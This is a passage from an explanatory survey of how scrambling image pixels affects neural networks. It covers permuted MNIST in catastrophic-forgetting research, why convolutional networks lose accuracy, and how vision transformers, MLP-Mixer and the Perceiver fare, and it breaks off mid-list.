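Symmetry arguments can also rule out learning a particular function. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (Pozdnyakov, 2026) builds on Abbe and Boix-Adserà's bounds for noisy gradient descent. The Möbius function of a whole number is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides it, and otherwise 1 or −1 depending on whether it has an even or odd number of prime factors. Pozdnyakov encoded each number by its digits in a prime base, or by its remainders after division by many primes, and placed each digit or remainder at a point on a circle. Rotating these circles does not affect how well a fully connected network learns. Pozdnyakov proved that, with a realistic number of training steps, the network's chance of doing noticeably better than always answering 0 approaches zero as the numbers get longer. The proof would not cover a different encoding or a learner without this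 symmetry. However, Pozdnyakov expects that nothing can learn the function in a meaningful way, in which case the symmetry is not the only cause of the failure.

### Permuted MNIST and research on forgetting

A learner's indifference to pixel order is useful for studying catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network that learns one task and then another often loses the ability to do the first. Researchers need a series of different tasks for this, preferably of equal difficulty. They can make as many as they want by applying a different fixed permutation to the pixels of MNIST, the standard collection of 28×28 handwritten digits, for each task. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) explicitly justifies this choice on the grounds that random permutations are equally hard, so a lower accuracy on the first task than on the latest one measures forgetting.

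In *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013) compared learning a new pixel permutation to learning Italian when you already know Spanish. The underlying structure is the same, but the "words" are different. A network might keep its detectors for pen strokes and learn only which pixels now make up a stroke. They trained networks with two hidden layers on one permutation and then on another, trying 25 random settings for each of eight combinations of training method and unit type. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, improved the combined accuracy on the two tasks for every unit type.

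The networks largely succeeded at both tasks, but apparently not by reusing their stroke detectors. In the best network, the first-layer weights looked much the same before and after the second task, which suggests that the higher layers had adapted instead, though this evidence is only a visual comparison of one network's weights. The proof above shows why the tasks conflict. Rearranging the first layer's columns would let a network solve the second task as well as it solved the first, but the weights cannot be in both arrangements at once.

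Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, made permuted MNIST a standard test of methods that prevent forgetting. (Demis Hassabis was one of the authors.) Their method, elastic weight consolidation, makes it costly to change the weights that an earlier task A depends on. While the network learns task B, it minimises

*L*(θ) = *L*_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) *F*ᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

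Here *L*_B is the error on task B, θ*ᵢ is the value of weight *i* after task A, *F*ᵢ estimates how much task A depends on that weight, and λ sets the importance of the old task. When a network was trained on three permutations in turn, ordinary training made it forget the earlier ones. Protecting all weights equally reduced the forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn the new task. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned each new permutation and retained the earlier ones.

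Kirkpatrick and colleagues also varied how much of the image they scrambled. When they permuted only a central square of 8×8 pixels, two tasks relied on similar weights throughout the network. With a 26×26 square, the tasks used different weights in the early layers but still shared weights in the layers near the output.

Whether scrambled digits are as hard to learn as unscrambled ones depends on the learner. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) counted the digits that a convolutional network learned and never got wrong again during training. The count was 55,012 with the pixels in their ordinary layout and 45,181 after a fixed permutation. If such a network were trained on a series of tasks that began with unscrambled digits, the first task would be its easiest.

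Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, argue that permuted MNIST is an unrealistically easy test of forgetting. Images under a new permutation look nothing like the earlier ones, so a network's first predictions on them are uncertain. In practice, new situations tend to resemble old ones, and a network makes confident mistakes. Their example is a Mars rover that drives onto new terrain, where the ground changes but its sensors are not randomly rewired.

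One recommended minimal alternative to permuted MNIST is a version of Split MNIST. The network learns the digits two at a time, 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, but must always choose among all ten. On this test, elastic weight consolidation remembered only the most recent pair, although it had done well on permuted MNIST. A method that trained on generated imitations of old images was nearly perfect. This is strong evidence that good results on permuted MNIST do not carry over to tasks that resemble one another.

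Large networks make the test even easier. *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* (2019) cites a method that averaged 98.42% accuracy after ten permutations, using two layers of 2,000 units. It recommends layers of 100 or 256 units and at least ten tasks. Scrambling only part of the image can restore some of the resemblance between tasks. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) varies the size of the scrambled square from no scrambling to the full 28×28 pixels.

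Permuted MNIST is still widely used, increasingly to study loss of plasticity, in which a network that has learned many tasks becomes worse at learning new ones. Farquhar and Gal's objection is weaker here, because the question is whether the network can still learn something new rather than whether it confuses new with old. After the first task, the indifference proof no longer applies directly, because the network starts each later task with trained weights instead of random ones. But if the experimenter draws every permutation independently, the hundredth task is no harder on average than the second for a given set of weights, so a steady decline in learning must come from changes in the network.

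Training a very wide network approximates kernel regression, and Prakash, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that permuting the pixels leaves the kernel unchanged. They attribute the decline in learning over successive tasks to a loss of curvature. By the start of a new task, the error surface has become flat in most directions, so gradient descent makes little progress.

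Current experiments use long series of tasks. *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) trains on 1,000 permutations, showing the network each image once. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) combines permuted MNIST and CIFAR-10 with tasks that shuffle or randomise the labels. *SingularClip* (2026) uses five benchmarks, including Continual ImageNet, a series of 500 two-class photograph classification tasks. The paper notes that a new permutation forces a network to relearn its whole internal representation, but that it can learn new labels by changing only its last layer.

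All of these tasks change abruptly. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) examines whether networks still lose plasticity when the data change slowly, and adds two text-generation tasks for studying this loss in language models.

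## Why convolutional networks lose accuracy

A fully connected network can compensate for scrambled pixels by rearranging its first-layer weights, but a convolutional network has too few separate weights to do this. Scrambling first disrupts its small filters, then its weight sharing and pooling, which merges neighbouring filter outputs into one number.

### An edge before and after scrambling

The two eight-pixel rows used earlier, one with a bright bar and one with the same bar moved one pixel to the right, illustrate each stage. A filter two pixels wide subtracts the left pixel from the right one and replaces negative results with zero, so it responds where a row changes from dark to bright. The network applies this filter at all seven positions. Pooling then keeps the largest of the first four outputs and the largest of the last three.

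```
                         row                filter outputs    pooled
bar                      2 2 9 9 9 2 2 2    0 7 0 0 0 0 0     7 0
shifted bar              2 2 2 9 9 9 2 2    0 0 7 0 0 0 0     7 0
bar, scrambled           2 9 2 9 2 2 9 2    7 0 7 0 0 7 0     7 7
shifted bar, scrambled   9 9 2 9 2 2 2 2    0 0 7 0 0 0 0     7 0
```

In the natural rows, the filter's response moves with the bar, but pooling outputs 7 and 0 for both positions, so whatever later layers learn about the bar in one position also works in the other. In the scrambled rows, the same movement changes the pooled outputs.

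First, scrambling may move the pixels on either side of an edge too far apart to fit in one window. The left end of the original bar lies between pixels 2 and 3, which move to positions 8 and 7 and so remain neighbours by chance. The left end of the shifted bar lies between pixels 3 and 4, which move to positions 7 and 2, so only a window at least six pixels wide can contain both. In a natural image, two pixels in the same 3×3 window are never more than 2.8 pixels apart. After a random permutation of a 32×32 image, two pixels in the same window come from places about 17 pixels apart on average.

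Weight sharing adds a second problem. On the scrambled rows, the filter's first window subtracts original pixel 6 from pixel 4, and its last window subtracts pixel 3 from pixel 2. The last window therefore responds when the original row goes from bright to dark, the opposite of what the filter detects in natural rows. A network with separate weights for each window could reverse the signs in that window, but a convolutional network must use the same two weights in every window.

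Scrambling the pixels also affects training. Mori and Weber explain that a shared filter learns from every position in each training example, whereas a filter with its own weights learns only from its own position. On natural images, the adjustments from different positions tend to be similar, because an edge looks much the same anywhere. On scrambled images, nothing makes them similar, so they should partly cancel.

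Pooling then combines largely unrelated outputs. The first pooled value is 7 in both scrambled rows. In one row, two comparisons in the window gave 7 (pixel 4 against pixel 6, and pixel 5 against pixel 7), while in the other only pixel 5 against pixel 7 did. Later layers cannot use that value to distinguish the two cases. Pooling also discards information on natural images, but mostly about a feature's exact position.

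Cohen and Shashua (2016), in *Inductive Bias of Deep Convolutional Networks through Pooling Geometry*, showed that the shape of the pooling windows determines which parts of an image a deep network can easily relate to each other. When the windows pool adjacent outputs, the network can relate finely interleaved regions, like the black and white squares of a chessboard, more easily than large blocks such as the left and right halves. This suits photographs, where adjacent pixels are strongly correlated. Other window shapes suit other data; for example, *Analysis and Design of Convolutional Networks via Hierarchical Tensor Decompositions* (2017) suggests pooling each pixel with its mirror image to detect symmetry in medical scans.

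If the fixed choice of neighbours causes much of the loss, a network whose layers learn their neighbours should lose less. *Automatic Symmetry Discovery with Lie Algebra Convolutional Network* (2021) tested such a layer on four image datasets. The layer did considerably better than a convolutional layer on images that were both rotated and scrambled, but slightly worse on unmodified images. Its performance dropped significantly when its neighbourhoods were left at their random starting values instead of being learned.

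### How much accuracy falls

Ivan measured the loss of accuracy with a network modelled on VGG16, a deep convolutional design with 3×3 filters, and compared it with a fully connected network made up of only its final layers. Ivan kept the training settings the same throughout and used no data augmentation. The table gives each network's best test accuracy and the convolutional network's retained share, which is its above-chance accuracy on scrambled images divided by its above-chance accuracy on natural ones. Chance is 10% for all three datasets.

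| Dataset | Convolutional, natural | Convolutional, scrambled | Retained share | Fully connected, natural | Fully connected, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.5% | 98.2% | 99% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 94.3% | 89.6% | 94% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 88.9% | 57.3% | 60% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

The convolutional network lost 1.3 percentage points on digits, 4.7 on clothing and 31.6 on photographs. Ivan describes these datasets as increasingly complex. The CIFAR-10 photographs are in colour, their objects are off-centre and their backgrounds vary. The loss also closely follows convolution's original advantage over the fully connected network, which was 0.8, 3.3 and 29.6 points. In each case, scrambling removed the whole advantage and slightly more. Complexity therefore seems to matter mainly because convolution helps more with complex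 images.

The pattern is less clear for error rates. Scrambling the pixels multiplied the convolutional network's errors by 3.6 on digits, 1.8 on clothing and 3.8 on photographs. The loss of accuracy on digits looks small in percentage points partly because the network made so few errors on the unscrambled images.

The more recent comparison by Zhang and Louis, on a two-class version of MNIST, gave the same ordering. A fixed permutation raised the error of ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network, from 1.4–2.5% to 4.1–6.0%, depending on the optimiser and on when training stopped. The fully connected network's error stayed at about 3%, between the two ranges.

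### Why accuracy stays above chance

Scrambling disrupts the early layers most, but the final layers of Ivan's network are fully connected, so they combine outputs from the whole image with a separate weight for each position. Because the permutation is fixed, these layers can learn how the output at each position relates to the label. A filter could also pass pixels on unchanged, with a central weight of 1 and zeros elsewhere. The final layers would then receive the original pixel values, except for those lost in pooling.

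The network's mistakes suggest that it still used real similarities between classes. Whether it trained on natural or scrambled photographs, it was most accurate on ships and automobiles and most often confused cats with dogs. Ivan also compared how often the two trained networks gave each answer and found an average correlation of 0.87 across the ten classes. This is weaker evidence, because the correct answers were the most common for both networks, and including them raises the correlation.

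On scrambled photographs, the final layers scored two points higher without the convolutional layers than with them. Ivan raised accuracy to 62% by replacing the convolutional stack with two layers of 4×4 filters that sample every fourth pixel and so span 13×13 pixels. The improvement probably came from using fewer layers or from other changes to the network's shape. Ivan attributes it to the wider filters' ability to capture long-range correlations created by scrambling, but after a uniformly random permutation, pixels four positions apart are no more likely to be related than adjacent ones. Testing the same two layers without gaps between the sampled pixels would have been a useful control.

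Convolutional networks can learn to undo a permutation when they are trained with the original images as targets. Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, trained convolutional networks without pooling to restore images that had all been scrambled with the same permutation. The networks restored digits and clothing almost perfectly. On CIFAR-10, the reconstructions improved with network depth, network width and filter size. Each CIFAR-10 target supplies 3,072 correct values, whereas Ivan's classifier had only one label per photograph and did not find a comparably good solution.

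Cazenavette and colleagues also found that networks classified ordinary photographs, including ImageNet, nearly as well when the spatial filters stayed at random starting values and training adjusted only how the network combined the filters' outputs. Accuracy fell sharply if every channel used the same few random filters, and collapsed if the filters passed pixels on unchanged. The network needed varied mixtures of neighbouring pixels, but which mixtures hardly mattered. These results qualify the idea that scrambling lowers accuracy because a network can no longer learn edge detectors. Scrambling leaves the filters just as varied, but the pixels they mix are no longer related.

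### Partial scrambling

Ivan scrambled CIFAR-10 photographs to varying degrees using two methods. The first cut each image into square patches and shuffled them, using the same arrangement for every image. Accuracy dropped considerably even with patches of 8×8 pixels, and continued to fall as the patches got smaller. With 8×8 patches, 576 of the 900 3×3 windows in the image still lie entirely within one patch, so the first-layer filters mostly receive ordinary pieces of photograph. Much of the loss must therefore arise later, when the network combines patches that were not originally next to each other. With 4×4 patches, 256 windows remain intact, and with 2×2 none do.

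The second method went through the image pixel by pixel and swapped each one with a random pixel within a chosen distance. A pixel could be swapped more than once, so a few ended up farther away than that distance. Accuracy fell quickly as the distance increased, until it was as low as with a full permutation.

Ivan repeated this experiment using only one colour channel. Accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points on natural images and by considerably more on scrambled ones. Each pixel keeps its colour after scrambling, and the network apparently relied on colour more when shape was hard to use.

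How much accuracy a network loses to a given scramble also depends on the size of the patterns it needs. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) trained ResNet-50 to identify which AI model had generated an image. When the researchers shuffled patches of 32×32 pixels in both training and test images, accuracy was 99.4%, and with 8×8 patches it was still 92.5%. These generators differ mostly in small-scale patterns, which survive inside a patch, whereas recognising a horse also requires relating its legs to its body.

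In *What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?*, Alexander, De La Vega and colleagues (2023) measured local structure precisely. They split a sequence of inputs into a block of consecutive positions and everything else, then measured the dependence between the two parts with entanglement entropy, a quantity from quantum physics. They proved that a certain network with local connections can represent an accurate rule only if this entanglement is low for every such block, and that it always can if the entanglement is low enough. The entanglement can be at most roughly the logarithm of the network's width. For data without any structure, entanglement grows in proportion to the size of the smaller part, so the width needed would grow exponentially with that size.

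Alexander and colleagues then took recordings of spoken words and repeatedly swapped two random positions, making the same swaps in every recording. As the number of swaps increased, entanglement rose and the accuracy of a convolutional network fell substantially. A recurrent network and a transformer with local attention, which also process nearby inputs together, became less accurate too. The theorem covers what a simplified network can represent and does not guarantee that training will find it, but these experiments suggest that entanglement is also related to the accuracy of networks in common use.

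### Fitting the training images

A convolutional network can fit scrambled training images even when it does poorly on new ones. Zhang and colleagues applied a fixed pixel permutation to CIFAR-10 photographs and found that a small version of the convolutional network Inception could still fit the training set without changes to the training settings.

The results with random labels show how far training and test accuracy can diverge. With the correct labels and no extra measures against overfitting, the network classified 100% of the training images and 86% of the test images correctly. With random labels, its training accuracy was still 100%, but its test accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance level.

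Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labels for *n* different images of *d* values each. For their CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28×28 pixels, this comes to about 102,000 weights. Their Inception network had 1.65 million weights, but the proof does not cover that kind of network.

Ivan's network generalised from scrambled photographs, though less well than from natural ones. Later work has sometimes overstated this result. *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* cites it for the claim that large networks can learn a shuffled training set but will not generalise to new examples.

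### Locality and weight sharing

Comparisons with locally connected networks, which lack weight sharing, separate its benefits from those of locality. Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, built a network with eight convolutional layers, a locally connected version of it, and a fully connected version. Their test accuracies on natural images after 400 passes through the training data were:

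| Dataset | Convolutional | Locally connected | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 86.1% | 64.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 63.7% | 58.6% | 36.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.7% | 95.7% | 92.5% |

On CIFAR-10, removing weight sharing lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, and removing locality as well lowered it by another 21.3. Neyshabur concludes that most of the benefit of convolution comes from local connections. This suggests that convolutional networks lose accuracy on scrambled photographs mainly because their windows contain unrelated pixels. If so, giving each window its own weights would help only a little. These results come from natural images, however, and a direct test would require training the locally connected network on scrambled ones.

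The value of weight sharing depends on the training data. *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* (2021) found that locally connected networks did much worse than convolutional ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet when trained without data augmentation. Adding shifted copies of the training images reduced the gap. This makes sense because shifting an image moves the same pattern to a different position, so separate filters can learn from several copies what a shared filter would learn from one.

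Whether sharing weights across positions helps also depends on the task. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (2020) analyses a task in which the label depends on a few consecutive inputs at a fixed position. Locally connected networks, which don't share weights, learn this task as well as convolutional networks do, because nothing learned at one position needs to be applied at another.

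*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) examines the opposite case, artificial sequences built by the same rules at every position. Each hidden symbol expands into a group of lower-level symbols in one of *m* ways, over several levels, and the learner must predict the last symbol of the sequence. A learner that works out the rules separately at each position needs a number of examples proportional to *m*^(2ℓ+1) to uncover ℓ levels. For a learner that reuses the rules across positions, the number is proportional to only *m*^(ℓ+2). With *m* = 6, both learners need the same number of examples to uncover one level, but the first needs 36 times as many as the second to uncover three levels. The error of convolutional networks fell at the faster rate predicted for learners that reuse the rules, while the error of transformers fell at the slower rate.

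The effect of weight sharing also depends on network width. According to *Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning* (2023), convolutional and locally connected networks with one hidden layer become the same kernel method when they are infinitely wide, so weight sharing makes no difference. At finite width, a convolutional network can learn how much the similarity between any patch of one image and any patch of another should count, while a locally connected network can adjust this only for patches in the same position.

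Sharing filters can even be a disadvantage. When positions were correlated and labels were noisy, Mori and Weber's locally connected network could end with a lower error than the convolutional one, which they attribute to how the filters' errors combine. A slightly wrong shared filter makes related errors at every position, and these add up in the network's output, whereas separate filters make unrelated errors that tend to cancel. At the same small learning rate, the final error therefore grows with the square of the number of positions for the convolutional network, but only in proportion to that number for the locally connected one.

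## How transformers and other general architectures fare

A vision transformer has fewer built-in assumptions about images than a convolutional network, and it usually loses less accuracy when the pixels are scrambled. How much it loses depends mainly on how the image is divided into tokens. A transformer with 16×16 patches loses a lot, while one that treats every pixel as a separate token should lose nothing.

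### Where a vision transformer assumes locality

Nguyen and colleagues find two sources of locality in the standard design, the patches and some kinds of position encoding.

A 16×16 patch contains 768 numbers, three colour values for each of its 256 pixels. The network multiplies these numbers by a matrix of learned weights, shared across all patches, to produce one token. Pixels in the same patch therefore interact from the first step, while pixels in different patches can interact only later, through attention. Two pixels in a patch are normally about 8 pixels apart on average, but after a random permutation of a 224×224 image, their original positions are about 117 pixels apart on average.

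Position encodings assume locality if they vary smoothly across the image. A common kind consists of sines and cosines of the coordinates. For a wave of frequency ω, the similarity (dot product) between the encodings of positions *a* and *b* is

sin(ω*a*) sin(ω*b*) + cos(ω*a*) cos(ω*b*) = cos(ω(*a* − *b*))

which is largest when the positions are close. With a wave that repeats every 28 patches, the similarity is 0.97 for adjacent patches and 0 for patches seven apart. The network therefore starts training with information about which patches are neighbours. Learned encodings start from random values and contain no such information.

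Smooth position encodings made little difference when Nguyen and colleagues trained a transformer with 16×16-pixel patches on ImageNet. Accuracy was 82.7% with sines and cosines, 82.8% with learned encodings, and 81.2% with none. Without encodings, the network treats an image as an unordered collection of 196 patches, so shuffling each image's patches differently would not change its answers.

### Shuffling whole patches

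Attention treats its tokens as a set. Let each row of a matrix *X* be a token. Attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, converts each row of scores into proportions with a function called softmax, and uses them to mix the tokens:

Attn(*X*) = softmax(*XAX*ᵀ) *XV*

where *A* and *V* contain learned weights. If a permutation matrix *P* reorders the tokens, the table of scores becomes *P*(*XAX*ᵀ)*P*ᵀ, which has the same entries with its rows and columns reordered. Since *P*ᵀ*P* is the identity matrix,

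Attn(*PX*) = *P* softmax(*XAX*ᵀ) *P*ᵀ*PXV* = *P* Attn(*X*)

If the patches of an image are shuffled, a transformer without position encodings computes the same result for each token as before, in its new place. Only the position encodings can make the order matter, and if they start from independent random values, no arrangement of patches has an advantage over any other.

The earlier example of a row of eight pixels with a bright bar shows why scrambling pixels is different. Suppose each patch contains two pixels.

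```
bar                 (2 2) (9 9) (9 2) (2 2)
patches shuffled    (9 2) (2 2) (2 2) (9 9)
pixels scrambled    (2 9) (2 9) (2 2) (9 2)
```

Shuffling the patches gives the transformer the same four patches in a different order, but scrambling the pixels changes the patches themselves. The solid middle of the bar, (9 9), is gone, and (2 9) appears twice, first with original pixels 6 and 4 and then with pixels 7 and 5. The shared matrix converts both copies into the same numbers, so only the position encodings distinguish them in later layers.

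A third kind of scramble rearranges the pixels inside every patch in the same way. It does no harm, because reordering the columns of the shared matrix compensates for it. If each patch had its own internal rearrangement, one matrix could not compensate for them all.

Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022), in *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, cut the 32×32-pixel photographs of CIFAR-100 into square blocks and moved the blocks by a fixed permutation, trying several block sizes from 2×2 pixels upwards. Their transformer used 2×2 patches, so the shuffle never broke up a patch. The transformer was equally accurate at every block size, while two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, did poorly when the blocks were small. These results are sometimes relevant to scrambled pixels, but they do not show how a transformer performs when the shuffle breaks up its patches.

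The transformer also learned which patches were neighbours in the original photographs. After it was trained on shuffled images, the similarities between its position encodings showed no obvious pattern. When Jelassi and colleagues applied the inverse permutation to these similarities, they found that patches that had originally been neighbours had similar encodings.

Jelassi and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer, in which attention depends only on the position encodings, can learn which patches belong together. Their artificial images contain several groups of patches, and the patches in a group can be anywhere in the image. In one group, every patch carries a feature whose sign gives the correct label. A few patches outside that group carry the same feature with random signs, and these outnumber the informative ones. A network that adds up all the signs therefore fails, but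 the transformer, trained by gradient descent, learns the groups and then the labels. Transformers do not always learn such groups, however. When the patches were pure noise and a small convolutional network supplied the labels, a transformer reached a low test error even though its position encodings did not reflect the groups.

A network can be unaffected by patch order without using attention. *MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) introduced a network that uses no attention, and no convolution beyond cutting the image into patches. It arranges the patches in a table with one row per patch and one column per feature. One small fully connected network mixes information between patches by combining the values in each column, and another combines the values in each row. The first has a separate weight for each patch position, so Mixer needs no position encodings. Shuffling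 the patches, and rearranging the pixels inside all of them in the same way, left Mixer's learning curve unchanged. ResNet-50, the convolutional network in the comparison, became much less accurate.

All of these networks trained on shuffled images. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) instead shuffled square blocks of the images only after training, and did not train the networks further. Transformers kept more of their accuracy than convolutional networks did. The transformers' accuracy was highest when the blocks matched their input patches, because the shuffle then moved the patches without changing their contents.

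### Scrambling pixels across patches

Nguyen and colleagues broke up the patches gradually by swapping more and more pairs of pixels. At each stage, they trained a transformer with 16×16 patches and learned encodings. The middle column below is calculated from the number of swaps.

| Pairs swapped | Pixels still in place per patch, on average | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 82.8% |
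| 100 | 255 | 82.1% |
| 1,000 | 246 | 81.9% |
| 10,000 | 154 | 80.5% |
| 20,000 | 52 | 77.5% |
| 25,000 | 1 | 57.6% |

Accuracy fell by 5.3 points over the first 20,000 swaps and by almost 20 over the next 5,000. This is probably because a patch with 52 pixels in place still contains a noisy sample of its part of the picture, while a patch with one pixel in place contains almost nothing of it. Swapping distant pixels reduced accuracy more than swapping nearby ones.

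The full loss of 25.2 points is far larger than the 1.6 points the network lost without position encodings, so most of its dependence on layout comes from the patches. Training a transformer with a separate matrix for each patch position would help show how much of the loss comes from weight sharing rather than locality.

Tolstikhin and colleagues also tested a global permutation. They trained Mixer and ResNet-50 on JFT-300M, Google's private collection of 300 million labelled images. They measured what the networks had learned by fitting a linear classifier to their outputs, using five labelled ImageNet pictures per class. Scrambling the pixels lowered accuracy by about 45% for Mixer and 75% for ResNet-50.

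These drops must be relative, not in percentage points. ResNet-50 could not have lost 75 points, because after training on unscrambled JFT-300M images it reached only 73.7%, even with full retraining on ImageNet. Mixer therefore kept a little over half of its accuracy, and ResNet-50 kept about a quarter.

A shortage of data cannot explain these losses. The labels, drawn from about 18,000 classes, could supply about 6,000 times as many bits as are needed to specify the permutation.

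### Networks that take in single pixels

If patches cause most of the loss, a transformer with smaller tokens should depend less on the layout. Nguyen and colleagues compared 2×2 patches with their single-pixel tokens, which have learned position encodings, on ordinary photographs:

| Dataset and size of network | 2×2 patches | Single pixels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, tiny | 83.6% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-100, small | 83.7% | 86.4% |
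| ImageNet at 28×28 pixels, small | 72.9% | 74.1% |
| ImageNet at 28×28 pixels, base | 75.7% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet at 28×28 pixels, large | 75.6% | 76.9% |

Networks that take single pixels as tokens also did better at identifying flower species and estimating the distance of objects. Rearranging the pixels makes no difference to such a network, so it should score as well on scrambled copies of the same images.

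The comparison does not show that removing locality by itself improves accuracy, because single pixels also give the network four times as many tokens, and therefore more computation per image. When Nguyen and colleagues held the number of tokens constant, smaller patches meant smaller images, and single pixels gave the worst result. Computation also rises steeply with the number of tokens, because attention compares every pair. A 224×224 image requires about 38,000 comparisons per layer with 16×16 patches and 2.5 billion with single pixels.

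Jaegle and colleagues' Perceiver avoids most of this computation. It has 512 internal vectors, each of which attends to all 50,176 pixels, which takes 26 million comparisons. The vectors then exchange information among themselves in an ordinary transformer. In the best version, the network returns to the pixels eight times.

Jaegle and colleagues compared the Perceiver with other networks on ImageNet, before and after shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way. "Coordinates" in the table means that the input for each pixel included sines and cosines of its original position.

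| Network | Position information | Pixels in first window or patch | Natural | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Coordinates | 49 | 73.5% | 39.4% |
| Transformer, 16×16 patches | Coordinates | 256 | 76.7% | 61.7% |
| Transformer, single pixels of 64×64 images | Coordinates | 4,096 | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| Perceiver | Coordinates | 50,176 | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| Perceiver | Learned | 50,176 | 70.9% | 70.9% |

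Scrambling the pixels reduced the accuracy of the two networks that process small groups of pixels together. ResNet-50, which has the smaller window and many more convolutional layers, lost more accuracy than the other. Networks that attend to all pixels individually lost none.

Every row except the last gives the model each pixel's original coordinates, so only the last row tests it without the layout. The Perceiver's 78.0% therefore shows that it does not need pixels in a particular order, but does not show that it can work without their original positions. The coordinates probably also helped ResNet-50 and the patch-based transformer on scrambled images. The transformer lost 15.0 points here and 25.2 in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, which supplied no original coordinates, but the two experiments also used different training settings.

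The difference between 78.0% and 70.9% can't be attributed solely to whether the network was given the layout, because the two networks also attended to the pixels a different number of times. Training with learned encodings was unstable when the Perceiver attended to the pixels eight times, so the version in the last row did so only once.

### What random crops reveal

The architecture in the last row contains no information about the pixel layout, but the training images do, because Jaegle and colleagues took random crops of each photograph before scrambling it. Someone who had only the scrambled images could not have made those crops.

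The eight-pixel rows show what this gives away. A crop that starts one pixel further left moves the bar one step to the right. If the experimenter crops first, the learner may see both of these scrambled rows with the same label:

```
bar             2 9 2 9 2 2 9 2
shifted bar     9 9 2 9 2 2 2 2
```

The first row alone is no reason to give the second row the same label. The shared label follows from knowing that objects keep their identity when they move and knowing which pixels were neighbours. Over many photographs, a learner finds out from crops how scrambled images change when an object shifts or changes size, and from mirror images that left and right are usually interchangeable.

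Some kinds of data augmentation reveal nothing about the original pixel layout. Changing the brightness of the whole image has the same effect before or after scrambling, as does MixUp, which averages two images pixel by pixel. Crops, mirror images and rotations do reveal the layout if applied before scrambling, as does CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another.

Most of the experiments have this problem:

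| Experiment | Augmentation that depends on layout | Applied before scrambling? |
|---|---|---|
| Ivan | None | – |
| Jaegle and colleagues | Crops and RandAugment, a set of random alterations | Yes, at least the crops |
| Tolstikhin and colleagues | Crops and mirror images | Almost certainly, at least the crops |
| Nguyen and colleagues, pixel swaps | Crops, RandAugment and CutMix | Yes, at least the crops |
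| Jelassi and colleagues | AutoAugment, another set of alterations | Not stated |

Tolstikhin and colleagues do not explicitly say whether they cropped the photographs before or after shuffling the pixels, but the originals come in different sizes, and a single permutation can apply to all of them only after they are cropped to the same size.

Both versions of the training set contain the same crops, so the leak does not undermine the finding that some networks do equally well on natural and scrambled images, but it does affect the scores. A Perceiver that had only scrambled photographs to learn from would probably score below 70.9%, and networks with patches or convolutions might lose more than the experiments suggest.

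Crops seem to help, but how much is uncertain. The Perceiver overfitted when Jaegle and colleagues gave it each pixel's position in the full photograph rather than in the crop. They suspect that it memorised training images from a few pixels that always had the same colour and position, which crop coordinates prevent. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) examined augmentation in contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, a fully connected network did almost as well with crops alone as with every kind of alteration. Crops probably matter more here than in training with labels, because the altered copies provide the whole training signal.

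Shrinking the images can also reveal how the pixels were arranged, because the usual method blends neighbouring pixels. Nguyen and colleagues therefore repeated their ImageNet comparison with a method that copies single pixels instead. The change lowered accuracy from 75.7% to 70.5% with 2×2 patches, but only from 76.1% to 75.6% with single-pixel tokens, so blending accounts for little of the single-pixel network's success.

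### Networks that depend on reading order

Some general-purpose networks process their input in sequence, which makes them sensitive to its order even if they are not designed for images. A recurrent network reads one item at a time and uses the same weights at each step to update an internal memory. In permuted sequential MNIST, a test from *A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified Linear Units* (2015), it reads the 784 pixels of a digit in the same random order for every image and then classifies the digit.

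Scrambling the pixels can reverse the ranking of two general architectures. *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) compared an LSTM, a widely used recurrent design, with a new recurrent network built to keep signals from fading over many steps. The LSTM was more accurate with the pixels in their ordinary order (98.2% to 95.1%) but less accurate when they were scrambled (88% to 91.4%). Scrambling separates related pixels by hundreds of steps, which favours a network that preserves old information well.

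Modern transformers can become sensitive to order when their designers make attention cheaper. Kutscher, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models*, trained four networks on ImageNet with the patches in six fixed orders, including row by row, column by column and in a spiral. An ordinary transformer scored about 37.5% with each. (This is low for ImageNet, so the networks may not have been fully trained.) The other three varied:

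- Transformer-XL processes the patches in segments and keeps a memory of earlier ones. Compared with row-by-row order, it gained 1.9 points with columns and lost 6.4 with the spiral.
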